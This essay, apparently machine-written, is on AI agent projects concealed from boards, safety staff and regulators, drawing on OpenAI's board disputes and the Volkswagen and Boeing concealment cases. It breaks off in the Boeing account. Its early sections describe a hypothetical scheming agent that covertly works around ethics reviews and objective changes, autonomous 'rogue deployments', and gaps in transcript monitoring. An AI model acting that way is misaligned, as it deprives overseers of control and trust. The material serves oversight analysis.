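# AI agent projects hidden inside a company from its board, safety staff or regulators, and the controls that would expose them

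## What counts as a hidden project, and who is kept from knowing

A hidden project at an AI developer is work whose existence, purpose or capability someone keeps from the overseers entitled to know of it. These overseers are the company's board of directors and its committees, its safety staff, and outside regulators. Much of the work at the leading developers now involves agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and taking actions without a person approving each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among the tools. Inside a developer, agents can also have access to the company's own code and be able to start training a new model.

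A director looking for one undeclared project would have to find it among the work of many agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that the developers themselves have published. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

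Much of this is internal deployment, the use of an AI system only inside the company that built it, though the word "only" is disputed. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer to count any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can buy the same model. Otherwise, they say, the definition leaves out models that do safety-critical work inside the company but are also on sale. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the safety group Apollo Research, narrow the gap by counting the prompts and databases around a model as part of the "system". By that definition, an agent built on a public model but able to change training code is a system that nobody outside the company has. Under either definition, a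 hidden project can use a publicly available model.

### Who hides what from whom

At the lowest level, a team hides work from its own management, which is easy to do. Stix and colleagues note that some organisations appear to let staff retrain a base model into private variants, which are hard to track. They add that an employee free to write the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before any request) could tell the system to serve the employee's own interests.

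Management can keep work from the board. Among the groups who might have access to a new model, Stix and colleagues list "CEO and C-suite, without access by the board" and the chief executive alone. They present both as possibilities and do not report finding either in practice. Directors who lack access to a model may still know about it and oversee it. The model is concealed from them only if executives leave them unaware of it or misdescribe it.

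Management can also keep work from safety staff while the board has a rough idea of it, which defeats the testing meant to precede wide internal use of a model. Anthropic, for example, set aside 24 hours before putting its Mythos Preview model into such use to stress-test its alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend. That testing period doesn't protect anyone if a few researchers are already running the model without the testers' knowledge.

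Or the company as a whole keeps work from regulators, with its board and safety staff fully informed.

Deception at one level also misleads the levels above it. If a team deceives its managers, the managers unknowingly give the board a false report, and the company unknowingly files a false one with the regulator. An overseer who catches a false statement knows that something is hidden but still has to find out who hid it.

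People also hide different things about a project. They can hide its existence by keeping it off every list. They can hide its purpose by giving overseers a description that omits or falsifies it. Or they can hide the agent's capability, so that overseers know about the project and its aim but not how capable the agent has become.

A project's purpose is probably the easiest thing to misreport, because the same model on the same chips can be used for many purposes, and a line of text can change what it does. Stix and colleagues recount that the system prompt of xAI's Grok 3 at one point told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation". This came to light in a public product, but the public would have no chance to notice a similar instruction in an agent used only inside a company.

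Overseers can lose track of what a system is capable of without anybody lying. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the January description may be badly wrong, but the company has no duty to update it if its own criteria treat each change as immaterial.

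### Confidentiality and carelessness

Most secrecy at AI companies is not concealment in this sense. Models and the methods for building them are trade secrets that cost a great deal to develop. Details of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, get around them. Another reason for discretion, according to Charnock and colleagues, is that news of one developer moving much of its computing to internal research could push its rivals to do the same. METR, an independent evaluator, argues for more openness in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), but even it grants that keeping a model's existence quiet gives the model some protection.

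Companies compartmentalise projects by limiting knowledge of them to named people who need it. They also set up skunkworks teams, small groups that work apart from normal management and review, usually with permission. Neither practice by itself hides a project from overseers. A project counts as hidden when an overseer entitled to know about it is not told, or is given a false account.

A company might object that overseers leak. Kwon and Casper acknowledge this risk with regulators, since information a company is forced to disclose can escape through transparency laws or a security breach. But they observe that other high-stakes fields have found ways for regulators to verify sensitive information while protecting commercial secrets. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties through secure channels.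 The risk of leaks is a reason to be careful about how overseers are told of a project, but a poor reason to keep it from them.

It is often unclear who is entitled to know about a project. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) leaves for future research how to divide the work among internal auditors, safety teams, outside evaluators and the board. If no rule entitles safety staff to hear about every internal deployment, keeping one from them may be reckless without being concealment in the strict sense.

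A project may be missing from a company's list because someone removed it or because nobody thought to include it. Charnock and colleagues expect much of the cost of reporting to lie in setting it up, including "constructing and reconciling an inventory" of internal models, which suggests that companies do not already have complete inventories. In a case of concealment, someone knows the project is missing and has usually done something to hide it, such as giving it a misleading label or telling others not to mention it. Some cases fall between omission and concealment. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish can discourage a company from examining its own practices closely, in case it finds something it would then have to disclose. An overseer has to find the missing project in all of these cases, but the reason it was missing matters when deciding what to do next.

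### Why outsiders see so little

When a company sells an AI system, information about it gets out whether or not the company cooperates. Kwon and Casper list the channels: the product's appearance on the market, user reports, researchers' analysis, press coverage and competitors' attention. A system used only in-house has none of these channels, so outsiders learn about it only when the company chooses to tell them.

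Before an agency can demand information about a system, it must establish that the system falls within its powers. That may depend on facts the agency lacks: how much computing went into training the system, what it can do and what the company uses it for. Kwon and Casper cite a bill before the US Congress that would oblige developers to hand over code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) "on request". A regulator cannot send a request to a company it does not know to be covered. Under that bill, they conclude, a company could run a highly capable internal system for years, in breach of its duties, and only a whistleblower or an eventual release would expose it. Nuclear plants, by contrast, have resident federal inspectors, and drug companies must file their trial protocols before testing begins.

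Outsiders sometimes learn about secret models through leaks or voluntary access, but both are a weak basis for oversight. A data leak exposed Anthropic's Mythos model, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in Fortune's *Anthropic data leak reveals powerful, secret Mythos AI model*. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to give the evaluator access to their most capable internal models. But any of them could have withdrawn partway through without public notice, and each could redact its own non-public information.

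Boards and safety staff are better placed, because the records exist inside the company, but there are too many for people to read. According to company figures cited by Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those, which is at most one in a million of all transcripts. The figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform. The monitors also look for harmful behaviour, so they might never flag an agent doing innocuous-looking work under a false description.

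### Loss of control and concentration of power

The case for caring about all this rests largely on the primer by Stix and colleagues, published in April 2025. They had two worries.

The first risk is that people lose control of the systems. Developers cannot yet reliably give an AI system the goals they intend, and a system with the wrong goals may scheme, which the paper defines as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". In the paper's scenario, an agent with the broad mission of improving AI research begins by cutting training costs to a third, and its developers reward it with more computing power and more freedom. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal questions and people who want to change its objective. It quietly works around them, and its success reinforces the habit. Each generation of systems then helps to build the next.

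They suppose that better methods normally make training three times as efficient each year, and that an agent doing the research raises this to nine times. A normal year's gain would then take six months, because 9^*t* = 3 when *t* = 0.5. They call this tripling the rate, but for compounding growth it is a doubling, which is why the year shrinks to six months and not to four. This was hypothetical in 2025. By November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues could cite METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice their earlier rate, with internal AI systems likely contributing. That finding measures progress on tasks rather than training efficiency, but the speed-up is about the same size.

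The second worry is that a few people use the systems to gather power, and nobody notices. If progress comes from better software, it needs no new data centres, so there is no construction or chip buying that might alert outsiders. In one hypothetical case, an executive and a small circle of trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. Corporate abuse normally requires many people and leaves a paper trail, and a coup requires conspirators, but capable agents could replace most of the people who might have refused to help or told others.

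Both scenarios are speculative, and the authors say repeatedly that public evidence about internal deployment is thin. The second is closer to the subject of hidden projects because people do the hiding, whereas in the first the agent does. METR calls the extreme version of the first a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that in February and March 2026 internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust. Agents acting on nobody's orders are a separate problem with its own literature, but unexplained computing use looks much the same in the records whether an agent or an executive is behind it.

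### The position in late 2026

Companies have long used models in-house before selling them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished its Voice Engine in late 2022 but released it in early 2024. Now some models may never be released. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of 24 November. The sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, or whether to train new ones at all.

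The sources are anonymous, but public evidence supports the central claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

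None of this makes those models hidden projects, since their existence is public and nothing in the Axios report suggests that either board is unaware of them. But outsiders get to examine a system when it is released, so they never get that chance with a model that stays in-house permanently.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an agent project proved to have been hidden from a developer's own board, though some cases come close. Rude Vulture's *xAI Ran Secret Tests Where AI Pretended to Be Human Employees*, which is not a strong source, reports that xAI engineer Sulaiman Ghori described the company testing agents as virtual employees without announcing it to staff, some of whom went to meet a colleague and found an empty desk. Those staff were not responsible for oversight, however, and the account doesn't establish what xAI's directors knew. After incidents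 involving OpenAI's agents, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered the incidents. His point concerns disclosure to the public rather than to a board.

The absence of a known case is weak evidence either way, because a well-hidden project would leave no public trace, just like one that never existed. The closest cases available to study are the disputes over what OpenAI's executives told their board, and frauds at companies in other industries, where courts and investigators later established who had hidden what from whom.

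## What OpenAI's board was and was not told

In 2022 and 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Its directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also a director. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, later testified that she had believed this structure could resist investor pressure. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), which covered her testimony, the arrangement depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed.

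Most of what is known about what those directors heard comes from two journalistic investigations and a lawsuit. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reconstructed the events for her book *The Optimist* (2025), and Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated Altman for The New Yorker in April 2026. That spring, former directors and executives testified under oath in the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. These accounts are less independent than they seem, and a charge that appears in all of them may rest on one witness. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, supplied most of the documents behind the case against Altman, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz presumes in *OpenAI #12* (2025) that she was also a source for Hagey.

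Several of the disputes concern the deployment safety board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel that had to approve risky releases of OpenAI's models. It was separate from the board of directors. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who was a director until November 2023, testified that the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. The panel's approval did not prove that a model was safe, but a director could at least check whether the panel had given it.

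### ChatGPT and the GPT-4 approvals

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without first telling its board. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto reported that this did not surprise Toner, who was used to a board that wasn't well informed and had concluded that Altman was not motivated to help directors oversee him. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness, but she and Toner agree on this point.

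Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's firing, answered Toner in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model already available for more than eight months. If so, the launch may have looked minor to the people running it. Their reply is much more relevant to how risky the release was than to whether the company should have told its directors about it.

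The directors were unaware of ChatGPT for only a very short time, because the product was public and screenshots of it circulated. If ChatGPT had been an agent for internal use, there would have been no screenshots to alert them.

The board also knew little about GPT-4, the more powerful model that OpenAI was preparing. Nathan Labenz was one of the outsiders whom OpenAI asked to attack the model before its release. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he says he learned from an encounter with the board that it had not tried the model and was unaware of its jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). This could have happened without anyone lying, but it meant that directors had no experience of their own to help them judge what they heard about GPT-4.

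In December 2022 Altman told the board that the deployment safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. When Toner asked for the documents, she learned that the safety board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's 2025 summary of Hagey's reporting. Mowshowitz takes the same count from Hagey. Other accounts don't all give the same number, but they agree that the safety board had not approved everything Altman said it had.

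The people on the panel knew what they had approved. It is less certain whether Altman knew his statement was wrong or was repeating something a subordinate had told him. Toner could find the error without settling that, because she knew what the claim was and that a record of it should exist, so she could ask to see it.

She could not have done the same for the test in India. Microsoft had tested GPT-4 there without the panel's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors, one of whom learned of it in passing from an employee. Employees at both companies must have known about the test while it was running, but the board had no regular way to hear from them. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) counts the episode among the red flags that led to Altman's firing.

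Accounts of the test differ on which model was used and who was responsible. Some describe the model as an early version of ChatGPT and others as GPT-4. Mowshowitz identifies it as GPT-4 in the form of Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft later built into its search engine, and writes that Altman "allowed" the test. The DeepLearning.AI summary attributes the test to Microsoft and faults Altman only for not reporting it. One press report of McCauley's testimony links the India launch to GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI did not announce until November 2023, so the report appears to confuse two separate incidents. The accounts agree that a required review did not happen before people used the model, and that Altman did not tell the directors.

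### The Startup Fund

The next surprise was unrelated to safety and concerned OpenAI's $175 million Startup Fund, which invested in young companies. According to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which draws on Hagey's reporting, a director learned by chance in the summer of 2023 that the fund was allegedly not paying out to its intended investors. The board took months more to find out that Altman personally owned the fund.

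Altman replied that he did not benefit from owning the fund. According to Mowshowitz, he also said that the ownership was temporary and for tax reasons, and OpenAI transferred the fund out of his name in 2024. A person can be a fund's legal owner without profiting from it, and nothing in these accounts shows that Altman profited. But directors need to know what a chief executive owns before they judge whether he has a conflict of interest.

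By Toner's account, no single episode had been enough to make directors act. "Sam could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", she said on a podcast in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). She said the four directors who fired him concluded that they couldn't believe him only after years of this. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Her description fits the fund, where Altman's explanation may even have been true. A director who assesses each explanation separately can reasonably accept every one, and would see the pattern only by keeping a list.

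### Twenty per cent of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a superalignment team to find ways for people to control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. Staff have estimated that the team received 1% to 2%, but OpenAI disputes those estimates.

The promised 20% and the estimated 1% or 2% may be shares of different totals. The promise covered computing power secured by July 2023, and OpenAI kept acquiring more. If the total quadrupled, 5% of the new total would be enough to keep the promise. For 2% to be enough, the total would have had to grow tenfold, which seems unlikely because OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, less than a year after announcing it. If the estimates are right, OpenAI probably still fell short of its promise, but by less than a comparison of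 20% with 1% or 2% suggests.

The company made this promise to the public, and it isn't clear what directors heard about how the company was keeping it. It belongs here because it is the only one of these disputes that computing records could settle. Anyone with the allocation logs could add up the team's hours on the company's chips and divide by the hours promised. Without the logs, outsiders have to choose between what staff remember and the company's denial.

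### GPT-4 Turbo and a message to the general counsel

In the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, an executive, Murati, received the false statement. She testified in a video deposition that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. Murati had messaged Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel, to check. According to Hagey's reporting, Kwon denied having said it.

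If Murati had not written to Kwon, she might have told colleagues or directors in good faith that the lawyers had cleared the model. The check worked because Altman had attributed the opinion to someone she could ask. A vaguer claim, such as that the model was too similar to GPT-4 to need a review, would have been much harder to test.

The evidence is weaker on what happened to the model afterwards. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, contended at the trial that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, had included the episode in a memo to directors. But when OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned him in October 2025, he said he didn't know whether the model had gone through the panel, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it", he said, according to the *Ilya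 Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Eddy also questioned whether Kwon was still general counsel at the time, and Sutskever could not remember.

Mowshowitz thinks the board was right to fire Altman, but he writes that skipping the panel for this model was "not crazy". He objects to the misreported legal opinion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, told the jury that a board could not accept a release without review, even if the model turned out to be safe. He also said it was unacceptable for a chief executive to fail to give directors complete and reliable information. Schizer was assuming the facts as Molo put them to him, so his testimony is evidence of what a board should tolerate, not of what Altman did.

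### The memos

By autumn 2023 Sutskever was ready to tell the independent directors what he thought of Altman. According to the Futurism account, he telephoned Toner, said little himself and suggested that she talk to Murati. After further discussions the independent directors (Toner, McCauley and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo) asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He produced a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". A second memo criticised Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

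Sutskever sent the memo in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "just find a way to make them [the discussions] disappear". He felt he had to report in secret even though he was chief scientist and a director, with about as much standing as anyone in the company could have. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) covers the company's dismissal of researchers, which put the risks of speaking up at OpenAI back in the news that year.

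One of the charges concerned what Altman told one director about another. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, according to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey. McCauley had not said this. Sutskever testified that he thought publishing the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he supported removing Toner. There were real grounds for disagreement about Toner, but the charge was that Altman had invented McCauley's opinion. Sutskever could have checked the claim by calling McCauley.

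The memo was poor evidence in the form the directors received. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Eddy went through it page by page with Sutskever and asked whether he had verified what Murati told him. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. He had repeated Murati's story about why Altman left his previous job at Y Combinator, a start-up investor. Murati had heard the story from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about it. He had also written that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, without asking Brockman. "It didn't occur to me", he said. The memo named people the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever did not recall discussing such interviews with the directors.

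He did not withdraw the charges. When asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said he had not, but that he had learned how much firsthand knowledge matters. He called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". The directors had secondhand knowledge and seem to have done little to investigate it before they voted.

Sutskever had conflicting interests. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". By the time of his deposition he ran a competing company, but he still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. Both his admissions about the memo's weakness and his refusal to retract it are therefore easier to believe than they would be from a hostile witness.

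### Firing and reinstatement

The board had shrunk from nine members to six during 2023, two of whom were Altman and Brockman. The other four voted to remove Altman and announced it on 17 November. They said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but they gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was told one minute before the announcement.

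The directors made Murati interim chief executive but did not tell her why they had fired her predecessor. Mowshowitz concludes that they kept quiet largely to protect her, because so much of the evidence was hers. If that is right, the directors could not use the evidence because of the same secrecy that had allowed them to gather it. At one meeting, Murati and other executives said the executive team would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes.

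Murati complained about how Altman managed OpenAI, but she may never have seen her complaints as grounds for dismissing him. She testified that he had said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he was at times deceptive. She also testified that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his dismissal, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

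McCauley testified that directors were meanwhile hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Nearly all of the staff, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Within days the board reinstated Altman, and Toner and McCauley resigned. Sutskever later called the process rushed and attributed this to directors' inexperience "in board matters".

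### The WilmerHale review

Taylor chaired the board that took over. In a message to staff that OpenAI published with the news of Altman's return in November 2023, Taylor promised stronger corporate governance and a board with experience in technology, safety and policy. The new board set up a special committee of Taylor and Summers, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including Sutskever, and collected more than 30,000 documents.

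OpenAI announced the outcome of WilmerHale's review in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It found that the firing came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. Sutskever's later testimony supports the finding of haste. Altman rejoined the board on the day of the announcement, along with three new directors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: The Board Expands* lists them as Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo.

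When Toner repeated her charges in May 2024, Taylor said he was disappointed that she kept revisiting the matter, and pointed to the review. The review is a weak answer to her charges because WilmerHale gave its findings orally, so no written report shows what the firm concluded about the GPT-4 approvals, the India test or the message to Kwon. Its finding that the conduct did not require dismissal is compatible with all of those charges being true, or none of them. When Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had reason to question the investigation's integrity, he said he had been too far removed from it to judge, but had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers.

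The lack of a written report may matter more to later directors than to the public. Directors who join after an oral briefing inherit its conclusion without the evidence. If they receive a similar complaint about the same executive, they can't compare it with the earlier ones.

### Testimony and verdict in the Musk trial

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business to enrich insiders. What directors knew was a side issue, but his lawyers used it to argue that the nonprofit no longer controlled the company. The jury in Oakland, California, therefore heard recorded testimony from Murati, Toner and McCauley in the spring of 2026.

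The three agreed on the main point, that they could not rely on what Altman told them. McCauley described "buckets of concerns", including lies and resistance to oversight, and a toxic culture in which others had begun to copy the dishonesty. All three had a personal interest in the dispute. Toner and McCauley were defending the most criticised decision of their careers, and Murati runs an AI company that competes with OpenAI. But they gave their accounts under penalty of perjury, and Murati's contains much that does not help the directors.

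Altman testified on 12 May. He denied that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity" and argued that the company could only raise the money it needed with a for-profit structure, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). OpenAI also argued that Musk had sued to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI. Its lawyers got Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee called by Musk's side, to agree that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's. Both points may be fair, but neither is about whether the board was well informed.

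On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously for OpenAI, because Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years, and the jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the case. The jurors did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

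The case was decided on what Musk himself knew, so the verdict settled nothing about whether Altman was candid with his directors. Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled that, because the jury would have been deciding whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose.

### Documents, luck and power

These episodes concerned products, a fund and a budget, and none was a secret agent project. In most cases, directors already knew that the product, fund or budget existed. The episodes are useful to an overseer because they show how directors of an AI company learned that their beliefs were wrong.

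The board relied for information on the chief executive, the person it was supposed to supervise. When someone made a specific claim that could be checked against a record or with a named person, one request was enough to test it, as when Toner asked for the approval documents and Murati asked Kwon. Directors learned of the India test and the fund by luck, through an employee's remark and a chance discovery. They had no claim to test in those cases because nobody had told them anything. An undeclared agent project would put them in the same position, and they would not know which documents to ask for.

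The directors also needed evidence they could share. By November 2023 they had a 52-page memo and the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but he was back within a week of his dismissal. They had not interviewed the witnesses, and much of their information came from someone they felt they had to protect, so they couldn't show it to the employees and investors whose support they needed. Toner could have shown the approval records she had openly requested as a director to anyone entitled to see them, without exposing a source.

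## How other companies hid projects, and how they were found out

OpenAI's directors never established who had hidden what from them to a standard that would satisfy an outsider. Courts and investigators have done so at companies in other industries, and their records show how people hid projects from those entitled to know about them. This section draws on six cases: Volkswagen's emissions software, flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, Theranos's blood-testing laboratory, Enron's partnerships, the robotaxi company Cruise's account of a crash, and Google's Dragonfly search engine.

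The evidence is better for some of these cases than for others. Volkswagen and Boeing each signed a statement of facts and agreed not to contradict it, though a company negotiating with prosecutors has reason to prefer a version that blames a few employees. Witnesses in the Theranos trials gave evidence under cross-examination. A committee of Enron's own board investigated the company but could not compel anyone to talk. Cruise hired the law firm that investigated it, but later made admissions to prosecutors. The Dragonfly account comes from journalists and their sources.

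### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2006 Volkswagen was developing diesel cars for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take effect. Its engineering supervisors realised that they could not design an engine that met the limits and attracted enough buyers. According to the US Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the company, they had staff write software to cheat US emissions tests. Regulators tested cars on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds. When the software detected that pattern, it ran the emissions controls properly. On the road it cut them back, and the car emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount.

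The engineers took the idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. An internal email from May 2006 called it the "acoustic function", a name that would not have revealed its purpose to a regulator. The email warned colleagues that the function was "pure" test-cheating and absolutely could not go into the American cars.

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) had to certify each model, and a carmaker had to describe and justify every device that altered the emissions controls. Volkswagen's staff explained their diesel technology to both agencies in detail but left out the software that altered those controls. The agencies relied on the carmaker's own list, and their standard test could not reveal the omission because the software detected when a test was under way.

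In autumn 2006, some engineers took their objections to the supervisor in charge of engine development, who told them to carry on and, in substance, not to get caught. His successor overruled further objections in October 2007. The engineers had complained to their superiors, as most companies would want them to, but those superiors were the people who had decided to cheat. The plea agreement describes six unnamed supervisors who took part, all ranked below the management board. It leaves open whether anyone on that board knew.

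In 2012 Volkswagen cars began to suffer hardware failures. Engineers suspected that the software was keeping some cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They used a document to explain this to two supervisors, who both told them to destroy it. One of the supervisors was responsible for quality and product safety. The engineers then refined the software to check the steering wheel, which does not turn during a test on rollers. Volkswagen told customers and regulators that the update improved the cars.

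Outside researchers, at West Virginia University, made the discovery when they tested three diesel cars on the road. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen's staff learned of the results in March 2014, but the company did not admit to the software for almost another 18 months. During that time, the California Air Resources Board asked increasingly specific questions and ran its own tests. Volkswagen's supervisors decided to look cooperative while concealing the software, and employees blamed the readings on driving patterns and technical faults.

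The regulators threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models, which gave the company a reason to answer them. On 19 August 2015, an employee ignored the script that supervisors had approved and told CARB that some cars controlled emissions differently on rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on 3 September.

Even that admission was incomplete. Audi's staff had told CARB in March 2015 that their larger 3-litre engines did not have the problem, and CARB approved those engines the next day. Volkswagen still denied in November that they contained forbidden software, but Audi admitted it later that month. An overseer who uncovers one hidden project should not take the company's word that it is the only one.

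About 40 Volkswagen employees also deleted thousands of files in the weeks around the admission. An in-house lawyer had told engineers that an order to preserve documents was imminent and that they should "check" what they had, which several took as a hint to delete files. The company later recovered many of the files. Securing the records before announcing an inquiry avoids this problem.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 (Los Angeles Times, 2017). The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, and reports that a grand jury had indicted six executives and employees. The company had already agreed to spend about $11 billion on compensating owners and a fund to offset the pollution. The scheme lasted nine years and put the software into about 585,000 cars.

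### Boeing's flight-control software

At Boeing, one office of the regulator had the crucial information, and the office that needed it did not.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, which made its nose pitch up during an extreme high-speed turn that passenger flights would not normally make. Boeing corrected this with MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down. One group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assessed whether the aircraft was airworthy. Another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much new training pilots would need. Boeing wanted that group to require only "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete on a tablet in a few hours. Boeing estimated that the alternative, simulator training, would cost $243.6 million.

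In June 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS could operate only in the extreme turn, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8. This was true at the time. Boeing then extended the range down to Mach 0.2, which covered nearly all of the aircraft's speeds, including those around take-off and landing. It told the airworthiness group about the change but not the training group, which provisionally chose Level B in August 2016 based on the old description.

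The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing attributes what happened next to two technical pilots, who were supposed to keep the training group informed but had not heard about the change either. One of them learned of it in a simulator that November and wrote to the other, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The other pilot replied that it wasn't a lie, because no one had told them.

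Up to that point it was a mistake, but a week later the first pilot proposed that the FAA delete MCAS from its draft training report, because "we agreed not to reference MCAS since it's outside normal operating envelope". The FAA had agreed to that, but only because it thought MCAS was limited to the extreme turn. The pilot repeated the request in January 2017 without correcting the error. The FAA published the report in July without mentioning MCAS, and Boeing left it out of its manuals for US airlines as well.

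Boeing's description of MCAS was accurate when Boeing gave it, but the product changed and the reviewers kept relying on the old description. The same thing happens with Kwon and Casper's hypothetical AI system, whose January description no longer fits it in March. Many people, including Boeing engineers and FAA officials, knew about the wider range, but by Boeing's account only the two pilots knew that the training group had not heard about it. If the two FAA groups had compared their descriptions of MCAS, they would have spotted the discrepancy.

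A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The training group learned after the crash what MCAS could do. The second pilot told an FAA employee that he had not known either. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

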